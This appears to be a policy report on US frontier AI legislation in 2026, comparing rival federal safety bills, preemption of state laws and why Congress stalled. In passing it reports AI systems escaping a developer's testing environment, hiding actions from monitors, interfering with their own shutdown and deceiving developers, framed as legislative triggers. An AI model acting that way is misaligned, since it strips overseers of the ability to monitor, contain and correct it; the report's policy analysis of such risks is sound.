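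These losses don't show that voters rejected preemption. Democrats won both chambers, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those Public First supported. Voters were also angry about data centers, a more visible issue than federalism. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centers with helping Democrats in key races, and Stan reported that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

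Still, the results matter for passage because a Democrat who might have accepted a federal ceiling now has less reason to fear Leading the Future and more reason to avoid looking friendly to the industry. The campaign against Bores also worked against the industry's goal in one respect. If it scares state legislators away from AI laws, companies will have fewer state laws to escape and less reason to accept strict federal rules.

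### The case for one national rule

The industry's supporters make three main arguments, which are not equally strong for every kind of AI law.

When state laws have different definitions and deadlines, companies must do similar work several times, which small companies can least afford. The think tank ITIF estimated in 2022 that fifty different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. No comparable estimate seems to exist for frontier AI laws, and the privacy figure is a poor guide to their cost. Privacy laws can affect any business that keeps customer records, while the three frontier laws fall mainly on very large developers, which can comply with all three at once.

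**Interstate commerce.** A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a rule in one large state can affect users in all the others, who had no vote on it. Frazier, a legal scholar who testified before a House Judiciary subcommittee, warned of "parochial, unneighborly state laws" that could keep all Americans from benefiting fully from AI. Research on environmental law gives this argument some support. Glicksman and Levy (2008), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption By Federal Environmental Regulation*, found that uniformity matters more for products like cars than for stationary sources of pollution such as factories, and an AI model is more like a car in this respect. But a law requiring companies to publish a safety plan does not make them build a different model for each state.

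**National security.** Frazier also argued that state laws could cause the United States to lose its lead over rival countries. A narrower version is more persuasive, because states may lack the secret information and specialists needed to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Lehane similarly preferred federal rules on outside assessments because assessors would need access to highly sensitive information. The Carnegie Endowment found universal preemption "likely unnecessary for now" but named national security risks as an obvious place for Congress to start.

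### The states' reply

Defenders of state laws can point to Congress's long failure to pass a general privacy law. If Congress blocks state laws before writing its own, people may have no protection for as long as the deadlock lasts, and companies would have little reason to help end it because they would already have what they most wanted. This was the main problem with the 2025 moratorium, and it explains why the issue did not split neatly along party lines. After the Senate vote, Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!" (The Markup, 2025).

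A ceiling could also do harm later, even if Congress passes a good law. A ceiling written in 2025 would have barred the audit requirement that Illinois adopted in 2026, and Congress might have taken years to add its own. A ceiling that expires after three years reduces this risk but does not remove it, because AI can change a lot in that time.

On commerce, states can cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision that rejected a challenge to California's pork rules, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A state may generally regulate what companies sell there if it does not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. To address security concerns, states could leave secret testing to federal agencies and still require companies to report accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law, which also weakens the claim that state frontier laws are a serious burden.

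The states' reply is less convincing for the many other laws on AI. A small company that sells hiring software in 20 states could face duplicate requirements, and the compatibility of three frontier laws won't help it. This complicates any trade of preemption for federal safety rules, because much of the industry wants relief from all the state AI laws, while most federal safety proposals would regulate only the largest developers. A legislator who cares about discrimination in hiring would give up state protections in exchange for safety plans about bioweapons. OpenAI's June proposal avoids this mismatch by preempting only state laws on the same risks, but most other companies would gain nothing from it.

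### Does the patchwork bring a federal law closer?

State laws have clearly put preemption on Congress's agenda. They have probably also led its supporters to offer better terms, although public alarm about AI grew over the same period and could account for much of the change. The patchwork of state laws has not produced a federal law, and preemption was prominent in the failures of 2025.

The moratorium's defeat supports dropping preemption when states get little in return, since it lost even though it needed only a simple majority. The rejection of the June 2026 draft is harder to interpret, because House Democrats may also have been holding out until they had a majority.

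Dropping preemption would also lose votes. Trump has asked Congress for a law that supersedes state rules, and some Republicans may accept federal duties on developers only if the law also ends the patchwork of state rules. A federal floor, which would let states go further, could therefore fail for lack of Republican votes, just as a weak ceiling fails for lack of Democratic ones, like the two bills in the earlier Senate example. Preemption seems to be one side of a trade, and the federal duties offered in return have been too weak to win enough Democrats.

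Concessions like those in the earlier cases might make the trade easier. Congress let existing state restrictions stand in the chemicals law and gave California a waiver in the car law. Hung (2026) discusses waivers for AI, as well as conditional preemption, which would let a state keep its own rules if they met certain federal requirements. An exception for California might reduce opposition from the largest delegation in the House, and companies would have two sets of rules to follow instead of many, roughly as carmakers have had for half a century.

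But California would have reason to doubt such a promise. In June 2025, the same month the Senate was debating the moratorium, Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking three of the state's vehicle emissions waivers.

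## How do the rival federal AI safety bills differ, and can they be merged?

Congress could combine most of the provisions in the rival federal bills. Several of the bills cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same threshold as the state laws. They also apply at different stages. One bill would have the government test a model before its release, another would have auditors check the developer every year, and a third would let officials order a shutdown after an accident. The bills conflict more over who may block a model, and most over whether states may go further than the federal rules.

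### The main proposals

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would create an Energy Department program to test advanced models. Developers would have to take part and give the department the materials it needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights.

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that relied on private auditors instead. In July they turned its safety provisions into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which kept the auditors and added a power to suspend models. Representatives Lieu and Moran wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) the same month. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Senator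 Kennedy had a separate kill switch bill.

Three more proposals appeared between September and November. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had not published their draft by mid-September, when Stan described it based on Reuters' reporting. In October, Politico published a leaked draft by Anthropic, which Hashim criticized in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

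| Proposal | Who it covers | Who tests or audits | Who could stop a model | Agency in charge | State safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | Anyone who develops a model above 10²⁶ operations | The Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing | Energy | Not mentioned |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft (June 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in yearly revenue | Licensed private auditors, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | No emergency power | Commerce | Ceiling on rules for model development, for three years |
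| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | All developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Private auditors, with licensed ones for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Commerce | Ceiling on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | No testing requirement | Homeland Security, after an incident | Homeland Security | Not mentioned |
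| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft (September 2026, as reported) | The most advanced models | In dispute | The federal government, subject to a court challenge | Not reported | Ceiling |
| Anthropic draft (October 2026, as reported) | Frontier developers | Private evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Commerce | Ceiling, including on state orders to suspend a model |
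| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | Frontier models | Outside reviewers | The federal government, in an immediate danger | Not named in the announcement | Floor |

Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would go further than any of these. The closest provision is a clause in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill that would require the Energy Department to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. Nationalization is one option it mentions.

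### Who would check the models?

Hawley and Blumenthal want the government to run the tests itself. The Energy Department would offer classified testing, with teams that try to get around a model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment.

Their bill bars developers from releasing a model unless they take part in testing, and fines violators at least $1 million a day. But a bad test result has no legal consequence, so a developer that took part could release a model that had failed every test. The bill is therefore mainly a way to gather evidence for a later law.

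The FRONTIER Act leaves most testing to developers and has outsiders check their work. Each tier has the duties of the tiers below it as well as its own:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with Commerce, and hire an outside auditor every year |
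| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed auditor, which reports at least every six months |

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that an auditor only checks whether a large developer followed its own framework, while a licensed auditor judges whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate. Under the act, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a higher risk than a less useful one.

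According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft also requires outside evaluators, but they could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. This matters because companies choose and pay their auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, warns that such auditors tend to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He was writing about the Illinois audit law and thought federal licensing could fix the problem.

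Government tests and private audits check different things, so one law could include both. Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon requires classified information, while auditing a company's procedures mostly requires access to its staff and records. A House bill from July 2026, AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), would have the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, evaluate AI only for nuclear risks.

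The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a private market for this kind of checking doesn't exist yet, so the government should do it first and gradually hand it over to firms it approves. The Hawley-Blumenthal program would suit that plan because it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A bill that relied only on private auditors would probably not satisfy Klobuchar. According to Stan, she said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

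### Who could stop a dangerous model?

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed on this point. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

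The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. Either order can cover training and internal use as well as release. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully defies an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

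A company can ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, but it can't go to court until there is a final order, except on constitutional claims. Commerce could therefore keep a model off the market for more than a month before a judge considered the department's reasons. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the act, still calls it "a visibility bill at heart", but one with "a big stick attached".

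Under Anthropic's draft, according to Hashim, Commerce would have to petition a federal judge to block a model. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

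Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could issue an order only after a "covered incident". That could be unintended behavior that killed at least ten people or did $100 million in economic damage. It could also be an AI system hiding its actions from a monitoring system or interfering with its own shutdown, so the department would not always have to wait for harm. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and the request would be considered denied if the department did not reply within five days.

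Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this act might not cover a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own use, because it applies only to companies that offer their AI systems to others and earn a lot from them.

The two acts also conflict over emergency powers, a problem sponsors could easily miss. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only means by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the act, no other law authorizes such a restriction unless that law expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's section on orders. If Congress passed both acts as written, a company could argue that many of Homeland Security's shutdown orders were void. Adding a sentence to the AI Kill Switch Act that expressly refers to that section would solve this.

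The disagreement over courts is also easier to settle than it looks, at least between sponsors who accept that the government should have some power to block a model. A merged bill could let Commerce block a model immediately but require a judge's approval to keep the order in force beyond, say, two weeks. The government would not have to prove its case during an emergency, and the company would get an independent decision fairly soon.

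### Why did the Obernolte-Trahan text change?

The changes made in the seven weeks between the June draft and the FRONTIER Act are a good test of what persuades a sponsor to revise a bill, because they were large and both texts are public.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest companies covered | Over $50 million in yearly revenue | No revenue test |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
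| Licensed audits | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Only the very large tier |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Emergency orders |
| State laws it would displace | Those "specifically regulating the development" of a model | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| How long they stay displaced | Three years | No end date |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for reporting violations of federal law | None |

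Many of the changes brought the text closer to state law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the June draft with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It found that the draft exempted developers with little revenue, gave companies longer to report incidents than New York or Illinois did, and didn't count a model deceiving its developer as a reportable incident. The draft also didn't require catastrophic harm to come from a single incident, and unlike New York and Illinois, it didn't require large developers to file information about their ownership. The July text follows the states on all five points.

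Bullock quotes the Illinois law as requiring auditors to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", and the same phrase appears in the FRONTIER Act's new rule on yearly audits. The June draft had no such separate audit. This is fairly strong evidence that the sponsors borrowed from Illinois, whose governor signed the law on July 6.

Outside criticism probably explains why the FRONTIER Act preempts state law more narrowly than the June draft. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet but said Congress should not pass it as written, because it would displace too many state laws. He suggested displacing only state laws on subjects the federal law would regulate, and the FRONTIER Act does roughly that. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan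 FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

The critics did not get everything. Bullock had also complained that companies might be free to ignore what their auditors recommended. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer must say how it will respond, and the auditor must tell Commerce about any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. But the act sets no fine for ignoring a recommendation when the danger is serious but not imminent. And instead of strengthening the whistleblower section, which Bullock thought added little, the sponsors left it out. (Obernolte was already sponsoring a separate whistleblower bill.)

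The emergency power looks like a response to events. On June 12, ten days after the date on the draft, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock argued that the government had improvised with powers meant for other purposes and denied the company due process. The FRONTIER Act would give the department a clearer power and the company a hearing, and its exclusive-means clause seems designed to prevent a repeat.

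Another incident probably came too late to shape the bill's text. When the bill came out on July 23, Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, said that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. The section on emergency orders is about 16 pages long and was finished by July 22, so the sponsors had very likely started writing it before the escape. The escape may still have helped them find cosponsors.

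There is little sign that rival federal bills caused the changes. The AI Kill Switch Act, whose text is dated July 13, also contains emergency orders, but its trigger, agency and appeals process all differ from the FRONTIER Act's. The FRONTIER Act adopted nothing like the Energy Department's testing program. Its text was published more than three months before the election, so the election cannot explain the changes, although the sponsors may have expected a Democratic House to demand more.

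These causes are harder to separate for the proposals that followed. Hashim argued in October that a summer of AI incidents had made stronger federal bills possible. Jacobs and Beyer both mentioned such incidents when they announced the SAFE AI Act, but the announcement came two weeks after their party had won both chambers, when it had become easier to insist on a floor.

### Which differences could sponsors split?

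The numbers are the easiest part to negotiate. The FRONTIER Act requires companies to report most serious incidents within 72 hours, while the AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. Sponsors could agree on figures in between without giving up what they care about most. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, and the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million a day for most violations, so a fine of exactly $1 million a day would fit both.

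Some of the bills' numerical thresholds determine which dangers the law covers. For example, a startup that trained a very large model before selling anything would be subject to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, but exempt from the AI Kill Switch Act, which has a $500 million revenue threshold.

The bills also differ in who can change the thresholds later, which could matter more than where the thresholds start. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise them but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would not be covered until Congress acted. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department propose any new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The AI Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security update the act's definitions every year. Legislators who distrust federal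 agencies may find it hard to compromise on who can make these changes.

Choosing an agency is a more familiar problem, and Congress could divide the work among departments. Energy could test for weapons knowledge, Commerce could license auditors, and Homeland Security could set the rules for shutdowns. The June draft would already require Commerce to consult the other two departments when setting up its AI center. A merged bill would need one definition of an incident and one place to report it. Otherwise, a company might have to report the same event twice under different rules.

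A bill's choice of agency doesn't always determine which committee gets it. The Senate sent the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to the Commerce Committee, although the Energy Department would run its program. The committee's chair, Cruz, was also negotiating the draft with Thune and Klobuchar, so at least in the Senate, one committee could have combined the bill and the draft.

### Could they split the difference on state law?

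There is no halfway number between a floor and a ceiling, but sponsors can limit a ceiling to certain years, subjects or laws.

The June draft would have preempted state rules for three years, after which its federal rules would in effect have become a floor. But licensed audits could have taken up to a year to begin, so the states might have given up three years of their own rules for about two years of the full federal system. Preemption also has to end when the federal duties do. If a merged bill took its testing program from Hawley and Blumenthal, the program would expire after seven years, and a permanent ban on similar state programs would then leave neither a federal program nor a state one.

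This difference in scope matters for two California laws that have little to do with catastrophes. Roll Call reported that, according to Trahan's office, the June draft would displace a law requiring developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. Both would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, which displaces disclosure rules only when they concern catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the new clause is aimed at the three state frontier laws and others like them.

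The FRONTIER Act also seems to leave states free to impose some rules stricter than any on its list. It doesn't mention state bans on releasing dangerous models, like the one in New York's original RAISE Act, or requirements to build in a shutdown mechanism. Anthropic's draft would remove some of this freedom by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, an Anthropic official said that the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it, Hashim reported.

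Narrowing the list won over some critics. In June, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the Obernolte-Trahan draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act still sets a federal ceiling, but Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, and Calvin called it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Both comments come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, a collection of praise, so they don't show how most critics reacted.

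A remaining objection in the same collection comes from AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, which wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Under the FRONTIER Act, states would lose the power to enforce their rules as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework. Commerce would have up to six months to set up a channel for incident reports, and until then companies might not have to report most incidents to anyone. Licensed audits might not begin for a year and a half, even if Commerce met its deadlines. The objection should be easy to meet by letting each state rule expire when its federal replacement took effect. This would add little to companies' burden, since they already have to prepare for the state rules.

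None of the AI proposals clearly leaves existing state rules in force, as the 2016 chemicals law did. The FRONTIER Act might be read to do so, because it bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". California could argue that the duties it already imposes are not new, but the sponsors' summary suggests that they meant to displace those duties.

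A clear exception for the three existing laws would burden large developers fairly little, since they can comply with all of them at once. Safety groups would gain less from it, because they also want to protect laws that states have not passed yet. Hashim wrote in October that stronger state laws were imminent. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, but a similar offer to California's privacy agency in 2022 did not satisfy Pelosi because it, too, left future state laws unprotected.

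The SAFE AI Act would avoid all this by setting a floor that states could exceed. Maloy, a Utah Republican, shares this position with Democrats, saying the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". But a floor would leave companies with a patchwork of state laws, and it offers little to Republicans whose priority is a national standard.

The June draft of the Obernolte-Trahan text would have displaced many state laws for a short time, while the other version, the FRONTIER Act, would displace few, but permanently. The most obvious compromise, which sponsors have not yet tried, is to displace few laws for a short time. That would restrict states less than either version and still give companies several years of uniform rules on the subjects where the three state laws overlap.

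## Why had Congress passed no frontier AI law by December 2026?

In September 2026 the Senate majority leader, a committee chair and a senior Democrat were writing an AI safety bill together, but they were stuck by the end of the month. If they had agreed, the bill would still have needed a House vote, which Speaker Johnson was in no hurry to hold, and the signature of a president who called the danger a "hoax". The number of other AI bills in Congress seems to have been a smaller problem than these obstacles.

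### False starts from March to August

The White House asked Congress for a national AI law on March 20. A week later, Washington had new momentum but "no roadmap on how to get there", according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). Republicans had seemed united, but Republican members of Congress disagreed at a conference that week about how AI affected voters and children.

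Members of both parties opposed the Obernolte-Trahan draft in June. A House Democratic commission on AI rejected it on the day it came out, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", Roll Call reported. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American labor unions, opposed its preemption of state laws. So did the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

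Ted Lieu, one of the commission's three leaders, said he agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but that it needed real agreement. He said his commission would finish its own plan by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year". On the Republican side, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported preemption but said he would look for an AI bill from Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than from Obernolte.

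In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn were trying to advance an omnibus bill that combined AI with children's online safety. They reportedly discussed it with President Trump at the White House on July 20, according to Duball. The bill's centerpiece was the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bipartisan bill that would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. House Republicans had left that requirement out of their own version in late 2025, and the House had a separate package on children's safety.

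An omnibus can win votes by giving the supporters of each part a reason to back the whole. This one also brought in a dispute that had blocked the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate passed 91 to 3 in July 2024 but the House never voted on. Rival texts from the two chambers probably did make a law less likely in this case, although the argument was mostly about social media.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, tried instead to build on an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, that Subramanyam wanted a committee to mark up the bill in September. He also wanted to add language on containment, which means keeping an AI system inside the environment its developer has set for it. He was responding to an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts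 AI models.

### The Senate talks in September

In the second week of September, people at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," one House Democrat said.

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar already had a draft AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites unnamed sources who called it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it within a week. AI companies and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff their comments on the text.

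Two of the sponsors described the bill differently. Klobuchar spoke of guardrails for "the risks posed by AI systems", while Cruz said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Cruz's description would leave out a loss of control over a model, unless it led to one of those threats. He may only have been giving examples, but by the next day disagreements over how far to go had resurfaced (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations and had made her concerns public.

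Other members kept adding proposals. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, published a plan to certify new models, create a federal AI agency and make companies liable for harm, with criminal penalties. Sanders wanted to pause AI development as well as ban superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal asked leaders for a vote on their testing bill, and Kennedy tried to pass a kill switch bill that would leave companies in control of the switch.

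The House was about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after the election. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay it until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By September 28, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

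The next day, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz, who said he was frustrated, told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." Any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

Newsquawk's undated *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a Punchbowl News report that the three senators had also been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems. It objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, which would let the department stop a company from using or releasing a model. The company's own draft later left that decision to a judge.

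### The safety groups' minimum terms

On September 16, while the senators were still negotiating, 20 organizations sent the Senate a letter setting out their minimum expectations for a federal law. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), published the text. The others included AI safety organizations such as Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Five individuals also signed, including Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act.

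The letter had three main demands, and the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, clearly met only one of them:

| Demand in the letter | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| The government, rather than companies, sets binding safety standards | Mostly not met. Developers write their own safety frameworks, though the Commerce Department could suspend a model in an emergency |
| Independent audits are compulsory | Met for large developers |
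| States can go beyond the federal rules | Not met. The act sets a ceiling on transparency, audits and incident reports |

The groups also mentioned whistleblower protections and rules on children's chatbots, but did not make them part of the minimum.

Safety advocates disagreed about how much these gaps mattered. The act's narrower preemption had won over some critics of the June draft but not others. Encode took both positions, first praising the act as an improvement and then signing a letter asking for a floor.

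Encode's two statements do not conflict, because a group can praise a bill as an improvement and still ask for more. But together they make it harder to tell what Encode would have done if the Senate had been about to vote on a ceiling. A published minimum is also a bargaining position, and groups often accept less than they first demand. The letter's signatories warned against trading strong state laws for "weaker federal standards", so a group that signed it might accept a ceiling if the federal standards were strong enough.

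The coalition had some of the variety that tends to impress legislators, but no AI company or labor union signed the letter. The letter probably did not cause the standstill two weeks later, because the senators were already disagreeing when it arrived.

### After the election

Democrats will take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. Republicans were about to lose the committee chairs and the power to schedule votes, which gave them more reason to settle in the lame-duck session. Democrats had less reason to settle, because waiting two months would let them choose which bill to move. Even then, they would need Republican votes and could face a veto.

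On November 19, Senator Hickenlooper wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader. He asked for a "day-one plan" that would support outside evaluation of models and reduce the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also suggested that Congress consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control, according to the letter published by his office.

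Van Hollen replied with his own plan. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he wanted mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers, stronger export controls, and action on the cost of data centers. He proposed to start with enforceable rules and work out a long-term framework later. That order could make a first law easier to pass if he did not insist on including all his other subjects.

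Senate Democrats also debated whether a new committee would help them act quickly, as Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described. There were at least three versions of the idea:

| Type of committee | Supporters | Argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate select committee | Democratic Senators Gallego, Luján and Hickenlooper | One panel could coordinate work that many committees now share |
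| Joint committee of both chambers | Van Hollen and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank | Congress needs to act quickly, particularly on AI that automates AI research |
| House select committee | Lieu, in a private proposal to Democratic leaders | A bipartisan panel could take up AI if Democrats won the House |

Senator Gallego's office said that his proposed committee should study national security, jobs, children, privacy, civil rights, elections and energy, among other subjects. Nearly every existing committee could claim jurisdiction over one of these. In September, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported Ben Ray Luján's version, which was also bipartisan. Hickenlooper added a partisan reason, writing that a committee could position Democrats as "the party Americans trust to act in their best interests". That might persuade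 Democrats, but it would hardly attract the Republicans they need.

An earlier House committee gives reason to doubt that a joint panel on AI would be as valuable as the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) suggests. When Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on climate change in 2007, John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, objected. The House let the new panel hold hearings but not write bills. The climate bill that the House passed two years later went through Dingell's old committee. An AI committee with the same limits could draw attention to AI without making a law easier to pass.

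This dispute began too late to explain why Congress had not acted before the election. It may have taken up some of Democrats' attention during the lame-duck session, though they were choosing leaders then anyway.

By early December, the lame-duck session had not produced a frontier AI law. The annual defense bill was an obvious bill to attach one to. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. Congress still had to finish the bill at the end of November.

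The AI dispute around the defense bill concerned chip exports rather than frontier safety. On November 23 Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, promised an investigation of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the Commerce Department. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, connect his statement to export-control legislation in the defense bill. Limits on where companies can sell chips might slow AI development abroad, but they would not require frontier developers to publish safety plans or admit auditors.

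### What lawmakers said

Members of Congress gave several reasons for the lack of a law:

| Speaker | Stated reason or objection |
|---|---|
| Cruz, Republican | The two parties had not agreed on the Senate bill |
| Cantwell, Democrat | Congress should not let industry "do what it wants"; a law needs strong standards and independent testing |
| Rick Scott, Republican | Congress had not finished its other work, including a budget |
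| Mark Warner, Democrat | "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" |
| Thom Tillis, Republican | Industry should first work out how to regulate itself, and Congress could then write some of its rules into law |
| Johnson, Republican | Companies can regulate themselves, and halting AI development would cost America its lead over China |

*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Scott and Warner were speaking to the Associated Press. Most of the other remarks come from Roll Call.

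None of these lawmakers blamed the number of bills. Their explanations are not neutral, since Cruz had a reason to suggest that the other party was delaying legislation, and Scott listed unfinished work as a way of saying that AI could wait. But any of them could easily have said that Congress had too many AI bills to choose from, and that would have offended almost nobody.

### Were there too many bills?

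Roll Call reported in September that neither party had united behind a plan and that new proposals kept "popping up". Each sponsor who pressed leaders for a vote was asking for time that another AI bill could have used. But some of the dozens of AI bills that Bullis reported were meant to help the industry grow and did not compete with safety bills.

The Senate talks are better evidence that the number of bills was not the main problem. By September 10, people close to the negotiations had already identified the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft as the likely vehicle. It had the support of the majority leader and the chair of the committee that would handle it. The talks stalled anyway because the negotiators disagreed about what the draft should do. Withdrawing the Hawley-Blumenthal bill or the AI Kill Switch Act would not have settled how far it should go.

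Rival bills could still have had an indirect effect. Democrats who could point to a stronger proposal had more reason to turn down a weak one, and Lieu's commission rejected the June draft while writing its own plan. His remark about Democrats being in control the next year fits the theory that they were holding out, but does not prove it. He also said the draft lacked real agreement, and he spent September promoting his own bipartisan bill.

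Democrats don't seem to have had a common strategy of waiting. Klobuchar said that Congress should "act now and not wait". The House Democrats who wanted to delay the recess said much the same, though they risked little by asking for something Johnson was unlikely to grant.

### Would one agreed bill have passed?

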